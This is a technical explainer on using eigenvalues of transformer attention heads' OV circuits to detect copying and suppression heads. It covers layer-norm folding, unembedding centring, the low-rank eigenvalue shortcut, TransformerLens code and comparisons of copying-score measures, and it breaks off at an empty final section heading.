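# Eigenvalue analysis of OV circuits for detecting copying and suppression heads

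## What an attention head reads, moves and writes

Eigenvalue analysis of OV circuits uses only a transformer language model's weights to work out whether an attention head tends to repeat the tokens it attends to or suppress them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as an automatic way to detect copying in small models. The technique expresses what a head does as a single matrix from tokens to tokens, then finds the combinations of tokens that the matrix maps to multiples of themselves.

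### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary that typically has about 50,000 entries. At each position in a sequence of tokens, the model returns a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

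The model turns each token into a vector by looking up the token's column in the embedding matrix W_E, which has one column per vocabulary entry. If the token is written as a one-hot vector t, with a 1 in the token's place and zeros elsewhere, its embedding is W_E t. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that transformer layers read from and add their outputs to. The stream is only a running sum. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, it holds 768 numbers per position and runs through 12 layers. After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary entry. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector in the stream.

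Every layer only adds to the residual stream, and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's components. This lets us study what a single attention head does to the prediction.

Each transformer layer has two parts. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function at each position separately. Only the attention layer moves information from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently. Studying one head by itself is therefore reasonable, though the head may not always be the natural unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads.

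### Two circuits in one head

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V map the residual stream down into a much smaller space, of 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small, and W_O maps from that space back up. Take a destination position i, where the model is predicting what comes next, and a source position j, which is either i itself or an earlier position. Write x_i and x_j for the residual stream vectors there. The head then computes its output in four steps:

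1. It forms a query W_Q x_i and a key W_K x_j. Their dot product is the attention score of the pair.
2. A softmax over all source positions turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. It forms a value vector W_V x_j at each source position and averages the value vectors, using the attention weights.
4. W_O maps the average back to full size, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

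Apart from a constant scaling of the scores, all of this fits into two lines:

score_ij = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

output_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The four matrices occur only in two products. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, determines how strongly a query position attends to a key position. The OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, points out that queries, keys and values are only intermediate results, since inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between W_O and W_V would leave the head's behavior unchanged. An analyst should therefore study the products rather than the individual matrices. In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 by 768, but neither has rank above 64 because the matrices in each product map into or out of a 64-dimensional space.

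Because attention weights are never negative, the QK circuit can change the size of a head's effect at a given source position but not its sign. The OV circuit determines the sign, so whether a head copies or suppresses depends on W_OV.

The split also limits the model, because the destination token affects how much attention each source position receives but not what the head writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", since attending to "keep" has the same effect on the logits from either position. They often found such errors in the weights of one-layer models.

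### The full OV matrix

The cleanest setting for the derivation is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Each position starts with the embedding of its token, x_j = W_E t_j. After the attention layer, the stream at position i holds its own embedding plus the output of every head h:

W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j

Multiplying by W_U gives the logits:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

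The term W_U W_E t_i is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which. Information from earlier in the text enters only through the heads. Each head contributes through its full OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

| Symbol | Rows × columns | Size in GPT-2 small | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
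| W_E | d_model × vocabulary | 768 × ~50,000 | token to residual stream |
| W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | residual stream to value vector |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | averaged values to residual stream |
| W_OV | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | what the head writes |
| W_U | vocabulary × d_model | ~50,000 × 768 | residual stream to logits |
| W_U W_OV W_E | vocabulary × vocabulary | ~50,000 × ~50,000, rank at most 64 | attended token to change in logits |

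Each column of the OV circuit's matrix corresponds to an attended token, and each row to an output token. The column for "love" lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to "love" with a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.3 times as much. The entry in that column's "war" row is the change in the logit of "war". Each diagonal entry is the effect of attending to a token on that same token's logit. If the entry is positive, the head's own contribution makes a repeat of the token more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

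Nanda warns that code often uses the opposite convention and multiplies from the right, so the OV circuit appears as W_V W_O and the whole product is transposed. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its eigenvalues, but anyone reading individual columns needs to check which convention the code uses.

The logits in the formula above are not a linear function of the tokens, because replacing a token changes both its column and, through a softmax, the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues remove this complication with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to save every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed, even if the tokens change. The weights A_ij are then constants, so the logits are a weighted sum of matrix columns, which is linear in the tokens. This justifies analyzing the OV circuit on its own with linear algebra.

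Real models depart from this picture in two ways. First, layer normalisation rescales the vector before each layer reads the stream and again before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this step folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a division by the vector's standard deviation, which changes the size of a head's effect from one position to the next but not its sign. Second, and more seriously, in models with many layers and MLPs, the full OV matrix describes only the direct route from a token's embedding through one head to the logits. Other components may alter what the head reads and respond to what it writes.

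### Eigenvalues of a map from tokens to tokens

When the vocabulary is small, a plot of the full OV matrix can be enough to show that a head copies. The LessWrong tutorial *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* describes a one-layer, one-head model trained to output the largest number in a list of integers between 0 and 63. The QK circuit gives the most attention to the largest number. The plot of the 64 by 64 OV matrix has a bright diagonal, which means that attending to a number raises that number's logit more than any other.

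With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. That is too many entries to inspect by eye, and searching for the largest ones finds striking examples without showing what the head mostly does. Eigenvalues can summarize the matrix because it maps tokens to tokens, so its output can be compared directly with its input.

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only stretches, shrinks or flips, so M v = λ v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. For a full OV matrix, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and the equation means that this combination changes its own logits by a factor of λ. Elhage and colleagues suggest picturing an eigenvector as a set of tokens that raise one another's logits, such as plural words or different capitalisations of one word. Eigenvectors generally have both positive and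 negative entries, so it is usually more accurate to picture two opposed sets, such as male and female words, where attending to a member of one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "he" and "she". Attending to "he" adds 3 to the logit of "he" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "she", and attending to "she" does the reverse. The matrix of these effects has 3 in both diagonal entries and −1 in the other two. One eigenvector is "he" minus "she", with eigenvalue 4. Replacing an attended "she" with "he" while keeping the attention fixed therefore raises the logit of "he" by 4 and lowers the logit of "she" by 4. The other eigenvector is "he" plus "she", with eigenvalue 2. If every entry of the matrix changes sign, the eigenvalues become −4 and −2, and the same replacement lowers the logit of "he" and raises the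 logit of "she".

A combination of tokens with a positive eigenvalue thus raises its own logits, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers them. A combination with an eigenvalue of zero, such as the difference between two tokens that the head treats identically, has no effect on the logits. Nearly all the eigenvalues of a real head are zero because its matrix has low rank. A matrix of rank 64, for example, has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which also makes the computation fast.

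Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, and each pair belongs to a plane of token combinations that the matrix rotates as well as scales. For example, suppose attending to "a" raises the logit of "b" by 1, attending to "b" raises "c" by 1, attending to "c" raises "a" by 1, and no token affects its own logit. The eigenvalues are 1, for the equal mixture of all three tokens, and a pair at about −0.5 ± 0.87i, which corresponds to a rotation by a third of a circle. The real part of a complex eigenvalue measures how far the output points along the input (positive) or against it (negative), and the imaginary part measures how much of the effect goes to other combinations. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are the tokens' effects on their own logits. In this example, both sums are zero.

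Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found such mixed spectra in models small enough to check by hand. The models had a vocabulary of six names and two marker tokens. They were given two names, one of them repeated, and had to output the name that occurred only once. A model with a single head failed. Its OV circuit copied well, with each name strongly raising its own logit and slightly lowering the others, but the head attended about equally to both names and so gave each a probability of about one half. A copying OV circuit does not by itself make a head useful, because the QK circuit also has to pick the right token to copy. A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. One of its heads had the spectrum of a plain copier. In the other, half of the eigenvalues were real and positive and half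 were complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this as copying in some directions combined with subtracting from the other name.

A random matrix has, on average, as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues saw the same balance in their models' OV circuits before training. A spectrum almost entirely on one side of zero is therefore unlikely to arise by chance.

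### Copying, suppression and induction heads

A copying head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying.

A suppression head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, both counted from zero). When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, L10H7 attends to that token and lowers its logit. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found similar heads in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using sentences where the right continuation is a name other than the repeated one. In each model, the head that most suppressed the repeated name attended to the name's second occurrence, with average weights of 0.934, 0.336 and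 0.527 respectively, and its output lowered the name's logit.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token after it, and copies that token. If "James Bond" appeared earlier and the current token is "James", the head raises the logit of "Bond". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that shows both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching concerns where the head attends and depends on an earlier head, while copying concerns what it writes. Nanda also describes anti-induction heads, which have the same attention pattern but lower the logit of the token they attend to. The two types can look identical in a plot of attention weights and differ only in their OV circuits.

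## Computing the eigenvalues of a head's OV circuit

The eigenvalues of the full OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E, can tell an induction head from an anti-induction head. Computing them takes five steps:

1. Fold the fixed parts of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights.
2. Centre W_U by subtracting the average of its rows from every row.
3. Choose the matrix that represents the attended tokens, either W_E or the effective embedding.
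4. Keep the product as two thin factors, without multiplying them out.
5. Multiply the factors in the reverse order and take the eigenvalues of the small matrix that results.

The first three steps determine which matrix the eigenvalues belong to, and a different choice in these steps can change the eigenvalues' signs. The last two steps only reduce the amount of computation.

### Folding layer normalisation

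Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, because it only removes the part of the vector that is equal in every dimension. If C is the matrix that does this, G is the diagonal matrix of gains and b is the bias, then

LN(x) = G C x / std(x) + b

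A head's direct route to the logits passes through two of these normalisation steps, one before the head's own layer and one before the unembedding. Multiplying the raw weights together omits the gains. Because the gains differ between dimensions, this distorts the matrix rather than just rescaling it. The gains can be included by replacing W_V with W_V G C, using the gains of the head's own layer, and W_U with W_U G C, using those of the final normalisation. The biases become constants and can be left out of the matrix.

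TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, can do this folding automatically. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which has no mean subtraction or bias, so only the gains need folding. For these models, the library's documentation, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, advises switching off the other two operations.

Only the divisions by a standard deviation remain. The final one happens at the destination position, where it multiplies every column of the full OV matrix by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the signs of the eigenvalues. The division before the head scales each column by a different positive number, because each source token has its own standard deviation. This preserves the sign of every diagonal entry but can change the sign of an eigenvalue's real part. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues ±1.73i, with real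 part zero. Doubling its second column gives a real part of −0.5, and halving that column gives +0.25.

For heads in the first layer, Elhage and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising every embedding vector in advance. An analyst can approximate this for later layers by rescaling the columns of whichever embedding matrix they use. McDougall and colleagues similarly rescale every query and key input to length √768 in their study of L10H7's QK circuit. When the model processes real text, the standard deviation also depends on what earlier layers have added, which a calculation from the weights alone cannot include.

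### Centring the unembedding

Adding the same constant to every logit changes the eigenvalues but not the output probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. For example, a head that adds 0.01 to every logit, whatever token it attends to, has no effect on the model's predictions, but with a vocabulary of 50,000, its full OV matrix has an eigenvalue of 500.

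The "he" and "she" matrix, with 3 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, is a small example of this. The eigenvector for its eigenvalue of 2 is "he" plus "she", which raises both logits equally and so can't affect which word the model prefers. Subtracting each column's mean leaves 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, which changes that eigenvalue to 0 and keeps the other at 4.

Centring W_U makes the entries of each column of the full OV matrix M add up to zero, so the entries of any output M v also add up to zero. If M v = λ v and λ is not zero, the entries of v must add up to zero too. Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore contrasts some tokens with others.

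Centring W_U also means that value biases don't change the nonzero eigenvalues. Some models, including GPT-2, add a fixed vector b_V to each value vector. Because attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the constant W_O b_V to the head's output, whichever tokens the head attends to. By default, TransformerLens moves these constants from all the heads in a layer into one output bias for the layer. An analyst who instead builds the matrix M by running the head on one token at a time, bias included, adds the same vector to every column. This changes M v by that vector times the sum of v's entries, which is zero for eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. A bias can still raise or lower the logits of particular tokens throughout a text, and an analyst has to look for that separately.

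Some models limit the size of their logits by passing them through a tanh function before the softmax. Adding the same constant to every logit before the tanh changes the probabilities, so TransformerLens turns centring off for these models. If a head in one of them has a large eigenvalue, the analyst should check that the entries of the corresponding eigenvector aren't all nearly equal.

### Choosing the input embedding

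A head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small reads the residual stream after ten earlier layers have added their outputs to it, so the raw embedding may be a poor description of the token at that point. McDougall and colleagues therefore use an effective embedding. They pass each token's embedding through the first MLP layer and take the MLP's output, with the preceding attention layer disabled so that the result still depends only on the token.

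GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so W_U is the transpose of W_E and the direct path W_U W_E is symmetric. If it raises the logit of "Obama" after "Barack", it must raise the logit of "Barack" after "Obama" by the same amount. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the embeddings, so it also tends to predict that the current token will repeat. The first MLP can turn the token's vector into something more useful for prediction. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small found that circuits that need a token's identity often depend more on the first MLP's output than on the embedding.

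To test whether later layers need the raw embedding, McDougall and colleagues subtracted W_E from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. They measured the model's loss on the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so removing the embedding did no harm. This supports using the effective embedding in GPT-2 small, though an average over all predictions doesn't show what any one head reads.

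Another of their experiments suggests that the effective embedding is incomplete for L10H7. At the text positions where the head was most useful, they replaced its key inputs with only the part that lay along the effective embedding. The attention on the most attended tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The median fall was 0.06 when they instead used a "context-free" version of the stream, taken from a run in which every position could attend only to itself and to the start-of-text token. The experiment tested keys, not values, but the context-free stream just before a late head is a reasonable third candidate for the input matrix.

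Eigenvalues are defined only for linear maps, and an MLP contains a nonlinear function (GeLU in GPT-2), so no matrix can reproduce it on all inputs. The vocabulary is finite, though, so an analyst can run every token through the MLP once and store the outputs as the columns of a table E, which has the same shape as W_E. W_U W_OV E is then an ordinary matrix with rank at most 64. It splits into the factors W_U W_O and W_V E, and the remaining steps are the same.

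The eigenvectors also keep most of their meaning. With attention fixed, the head's effect on the logits is still exactly a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. The table doesn't describe the MLP's output for an average of two embeddings, but the MLP never receives such an input from ordinary text.

No such table can capture the effect of an MLP after the head, because the MLP's response depends on everything else in the residual stream at that position. Whichever embedding the analyst chooses, the eigenvalues describe only the head's direct effect on the logits.

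A result computed with W_E alone can be misleading whether or not the model ties its embedding and unembedding. Suppose a head writes back part of what it reads, so that W_OV is an orthogonal projection onto some subspace. In a tied model with input W_E, ignoring folding and centring, the head's OV circuit can't have negative eigenvalues, because the same matrix turns tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. In an untied model, such as those in the Pythia suite, the head may have to translate from the embedding's directions to the unembedding's before it can copy a token. Using the effective embedding creates a similar mismatch in a tied model.

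Layer 0 heads run before the first MLP, so the raw W_E is the right input for them. For later heads, the spectrum is worth computing with both W_E and E, and stating which one a reported score comes from is also worthwhile. If the signs agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice. If they disagree in GPT-2 small, the loss experiment supports using E. In another model, the analyst would need to repeat that experiment before relying on E.

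### A 64 by 64 matrix in place of a 50,000 by 50,000 one

Write the full OV matrix as a product of two factors:

A = W_U W_O, with one row per vocabulary entry and 64 columns

B = W_V W_E, with 64 rows and one column per vocabulary entry

The full OV matrix is AB. In GPT-2 small, it would take up about 10 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, and the time needed to find the eigenvalues of a general matrix grows with the cube of its size. The reversed product BA has the same nonzero eigenvalues and is only 64 by 64.

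To prove this, suppose λ is a nonzero eigenvalue of BA, so that B A w = λ w for some nonzero vector w. Multiply both sides by A:

(A B)(A w) = A (B A w) = λ (A w)

This makes A w an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue, since A w is nonzero. If A w were zero, B A w would be zero too, but B A w equals λ w, which is nonzero. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of AB is an eigenvalue of BA.

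Each nonzero eigenvalue also appears the same number of times in AB as in BA. The trace of a product, the sum of its diagonal entries, doesn't change when you move the first factor to the end. So (AB)^m and (BA)^m have the same trace for every power m, and the m-th powers of their eigenvalues have the same sum. Together, these sums determine the nonzero eigenvalues, including repeats. BA has 64 eigenvalues, so AB has at most 64 nonzero ones, and the remaining 50,000 or so are zero.

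BA takes a vector in the head's 64-dimensional value space, maps it to logits, uses those logits as weights on tokens, embeds the weighted tokens and maps the result back to the value space. Copying means that the output vector points in roughly the same direction as the input vector.

A small example makes the identity easy to check. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a head with two dimensions:

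| Matrix | Rows |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| B | (2, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) |
| BA | (2, 0), (0, −1) |
| AB | (2, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0), (2, −1, 0) |

Attending to the first token raises its own logit and the third token's by 2. Attending to the second lowers its own logit and the third token's by 1, and attending to the third does nothing. BA is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying these by A gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which should be eigenvectors of AB:

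AB (1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2) = 2 × (1, 0, 1)

AB (0, 1, 1) = (0, −1, −1) = −1 × (0, 1, 1)

The third eigenvalue is 0, with eigenvector (0, 0, 1). Both products have trace 1, and this head's copying score would be 1/3.

The example leaves out centring to keep the numbers simple, but centring can change the eigenvalues substantially. Subtracting the column means of AB would replace 2 and −1 with 0.17 ± 0.80i.

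A further rearrangement reduces the computation when analyzing every head in a model. The small matrix is W_V W_E W_U W_O, and its middle part, W_E W_U, is the same for every head. In GPT-2 small, W_E W_U is 768 by 768, and computing it once and reusing it for all 144 heads takes roughly a twentieth of the multiplications needed to build A and B for each head separately.

### Norms and singular values do not survive the swap

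Reversing the factors is safe for eigenvalues and traces but not for matrix quantities in general, as Elhage and colleagues discovered after publication. Their software library for long products of low-rank matrices reordered the factors to save time, and it wrongly did the same when computing the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the published correction, Chris Olah, one of the group, suggests that the programmer may have assumed the eigenvalue identity also held for singular values, which determine the norm.

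The bug distorted one diagram, meant to show how strongly each second-layer head in a two-layer model uses the output of each first-layer head. One of the diagram's measures was for K-composition, in which a head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote. This should have been the norm of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices come from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. But the library moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other before taking the norm.

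The reordered product measured how much the later head's queries come from the subspace into which the earlier head moves information. An induction head and the previous-token head it relies on have this relation, so the diagram showed their connection clearly and filtered out others. The corrected diagram keeps that connection and also shows that two induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model has more composition than the original diagram showed.

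This fails because singular values depend on lengths. The singular values of a matrix M are the square roots of the eigenvalues of M^T M. By the eigenvalue identity, the nonzero singular values of AB are therefore the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of (A^T A)(B B^T), while those of BA come from (A A^T)(B^T B). Moving factors from one end to the other never turns one of these products into the other. In the three-token example, the squared entries of AB add up to 10 and those of BA to 5, so the norms are 3.16 and 2.24. The singular values of AB are 2.93 and 1.18, while those of BA are 2 and 1.

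A correct shortcut for the squared norm of AB is to compute the trace of (A^T A)(B B^T), where both bracketed matrices are 64 by 64 for a real head. In the example, this gives 10, as it should. TransformerLens instead finds the singular values of AB from separate decompositions of A and B, then computes the norm from those singular values, according to the source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025).

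### Heads that share a value matrix

In GPT-2 small, every head has its own W_V. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads keep their own W_Q and W_O but share one W_K and one W_V. Sharing reduces the number of keys and values a model must keep in memory while it generates text. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) describes this memory use as a dominant bottleneck.

The eigenvalue calculation still works head by head, as long as the analyst pairs each W_O with the right W_V. In a layer with 32 heads and 8 value matrices, heads 0 to 3 use the first value matrix, heads 4 to 7 use the second, and so on. Heads that share a value matrix can still have opposite effects. For example, if one head's W_O is the negative of another's, its eigenvalues are the other head's with the signs flipped.

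Sharing a value matrix limits how much the heads in a group can differ, because none of them can respond to a direction that their common W_V maps to zero. *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* (2026) studies this structure in W_OV alone, without the embedding and unembedding. In models of 2.8 billion to 235 billion parameters, a minority of heads have a W_OV whose square is approximately a multiple α of W_OV. The eigenvalues of such a matrix must all lie close to 0 or α. Where such heads share a value matrix, the paper describes them as different projections that map the same set of directions to zero. The heads in a group are therefore not independent cases in a count of copying heads.

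TransformerLens's older model class can hide the fact that heads share W_V, because it stores one W_V per group but returns a copy for each head, as the code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows. Other loaders may return only the stored matrices, so it is worth checking how many there are before pairing them with W_O.

### Precision and code

Rounding the entries of a nonsymmetric matrix can change its eigenvalues by far more than it changes the entries. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, but changing its lower-left entry to 0.000001 gives eigenvalues of ±0.001, a thousand times the size of the change. Developers often store model weights in 16-bit formats, so an analyst should convert them to 32 or preferably 64 bits before multiplying. Conversion can't restore digits already lost in storage, but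 it reduces further rounding error.

Using the small matrix also avoids a source of numerical error. On the full matrix, a numerical routine would return tens of thousands of tiny nonzero eigenvalues that should be exactly zero, and these would add up in any score that sums absolute values.

TransformerLens used to fold layer normalisation and centre W_U by default when it loaded a model. Since version 3.0, which Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the recommended loader leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for processing. Older analysis code can therefore run without an error on the new loader but return the eigenvalues of a different matrix. The documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* also warns against running the processing twice, because it changes the weights in place.

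The sketch below computes the spectrum of L10H7 with the raw embedding. The library uses the transposed convention, so the code multiplies the matrices in the opposite order from the formulas above.

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()   # folds LayerNorm, centres W_U; run once

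W_E, W_U = model.W_E.double(), model.W_U.double()
W_V, W_O = model.W_V.double(), model.W_O.double()

middle = W_U @ W_E                  # 768 x 768, shared by all heads
group = W_O.size(1) // W_V.size(1)  # heads per stored value matrix

layer, head = 10, 7
small = W_O[layer, head] @ middle @ W_V[layer, head // group]
eigenvalues = torch.linalg.eigvals(small)   # 64 complex numbers
```

The effective embedding replaces `W_E` with a table whose rows are the first MLP's outputs for each token. The input must go through the MLP's layer normalisation first. GPT-2's tied embeddings need no special treatment in this code, since TransformerLens makes a separate copy of the unembedding before centring it.

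The library can also do the factoring itself with its `FactoredMatrix` class, which stores the two factors of a product. The documentation in *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* bases the class's `eigenvalues` property on the AB and BA argument. The expression `(model.W_E @ model.OV[layer, head] @ model.W_U).eigenvalues` should return the same numbers as the sketch, up to rounding. In hybrid models, where only some layers have attention heads, the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* page notes that `OV` includes only those layers, so its first index may not be the layer number.

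Two checks catch most mistakes. The eigenvalues should sum to the trace of `small`, with their imaginary parts cancelling. That trace should equal the sum of every token's effect on its own logit, which can be computed from the two factors with one dot product per token. Code that passes both checks can still give wrong results if it calls `eigvalsh` instead of `eigvals` for another head or model. `eigvalsh` assumes a symmetric matrix and reads only half of the entries, so it returns plausible but wrong real numbers.

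## From eigenvalues to a copying score

The eigenvalue calculation gives 64 complex numbers for each head, or 9,216 for all the heads of GPT-2 small. To compare heads, Elhage and colleagues reduce each head's spectrum to a single number, the copying score:

copying score = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

For a complex eigenvalue a + bi, |λ| is √(a² + b²). The score is real because the imaginary parts of each conjugate pair cancel in the numerator. It lies between −1 and 1 because the absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values. It reaches 1 only if every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive, and −1 only if all are real and negative. The 50,000 or so zero eigenvalues add nothing to either sum.

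The score does not depend on the head's overall strength. Multiplying the matrix by a positive number scales both sums equally, so their ratio stays the same. A head with almost no effect on the logits can therefore score 1, so an analyst should also check the size of the matrix, for example by computing its norm.

The three-token head in the earlier example scores (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3. One of the QK circuits that Adhikari analyzed in the two-head model has a complex pair, with eigenvalues of about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. The eigenvalues sum to −5.2 + 2.3 + 2.3 = −0.6, and their absolute values sum to 5.2 + 2.8 + 2.8 = 10.8, so the score is −0.06. Adhikari labels this number the fraction of positive eigenvalues, but a fraction can't be negative, and two of the three eigenvalues have positive real parts.

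The score is the average of cos θ weighted by |λ|, where θ is the angle between an eigenvalue λ and the positive real axis, because the real part of λ is |λ| cos θ. The value of cos θ is 1 for a positive eigenvalue, −1 for a negative one, and 0 for a pair that rotates by a quarter turn.

A matrix can also have no nonzero eigenvalues. For example, this is true of the matrix for a head that raises the logit of "b" when it attends to "a" and does nothing else. The head's score is then 0/0, but a computer may return a number produced by rounding error.

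### The trace identity

The numerator is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the trace. We can show this by writing out the determinant of zI − M, for an N by N matrix M, in two ways.

1. As a polynomial in z, its roots are the eigenvalues, so it equals (z − λ_1)(z − λ_2)…(z − λ_N). The coefficient of z^(N−1) is minus the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. As a determinant, it is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and every column. A product that includes an off-diagonal entry misses at least two diagonal entries, so it contains z at most N − 2 times. Only the product of all the diagonal entries, (z − M_11)…(z − M_NN), can contribute to z^(N−1), and its coefficient there is minus the sum of the diagonal.

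The two coefficients must be equal, so

Σ_i λ_i = trace of M = Σ_t M_tt

The numerator of the copying score is therefore the vocabulary size times the average effect of a token on its own logit, so the score has the same sign as that average. The denominator only turns the numerator into a proportion.

This average weights every vocabulary entry equally, whether the token is " the" or a string that almost never occurs in text. An analyst who cares about ordinary text can compute the diagonal and weight it by token frequency.

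### What the alternatives detect

Elhage and colleagues found it hard to say what should count as copying. In models slightly larger than the ones they analyzed, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads copy something, but not individual tokens. Elhage and colleagues also considered measuring copying by the diagonal entries, by how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit, and by how often its own logit is among the k most raised. The trace and the fraction of positive eigenvalues are other options.

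Three invented heads show how these measures can disagree. All the numbers describe the matrices after centring.

- The gender head has a vocabulary of "he", "him", "she" and "her". Attending to any of these adds 1.5 to the token's own logit and 2.5 to the other form of the same gender, and subtracts 2 from each form of the other gender.
- The one-token head has the same vocabulary. Before centring, attending to "he" adds 11 to the logit of "he", while attending to any other token subtracts 1 from that token's own logit.
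- The next-letter head has the 26 letters as its vocabulary. Before centring, attending to a letter adds 1 to its own logit and 5 to that of the next letter, with "a" following "z".

| Measure | Gender head | One-token head | Next-letter head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues with positive real part | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 14 of 25 |
| Trace | 6 | 6 | 20 |
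| Tokens that raise their own logit | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 26 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit most | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 26 |
| Tokens with their own logit in the top 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 26 |

The gender head and the one-token head have the same nonzero eigenvalues, 8, −1 and −1, so no measure based only on eigenvalues can distinguish them. The diagonal can, because every token raises its own logit in the first head and only "he" does in the second. But the diagonal doesn't show how a head affects other tokens. It makes the next-letter head look like a perfect copier, while the low copying score and the ranks show that the head mostly promotes other tokens.

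The fraction of positive eigenvalues doesn't account for their sizes, so in the gender head two weak directions count for more than a strong one. The trace is the only measure in the table that depends on the head's strength, so it is hard to compare between heads. For example, the next-letter head has the largest trace of the three heads but copies the least.

Counting signs becomes useless if an analyst first replaces the matrix with its symmetric part, the average of the matrix and its transpose, to avoid complex eigenvalues. For a product AB with 64 inner dimensions,

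x^T A B x = (A^T x) · (B x) = ¼ |A^T x + B x|² − ¼ |A^T x − B x|²

This is a difference between two sums of 64 squares, so the symmetric part has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues unless the columns of A and the rows of B are linearly dependent. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) proves this for QK circuits and reports the even split in all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models. The same algebra applies to OV circuits. Replacing the matrix with its symmetric part preserves the trace but changes the copying score, because the absolute values of the eigenvalues change.

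### The diagonal rank test

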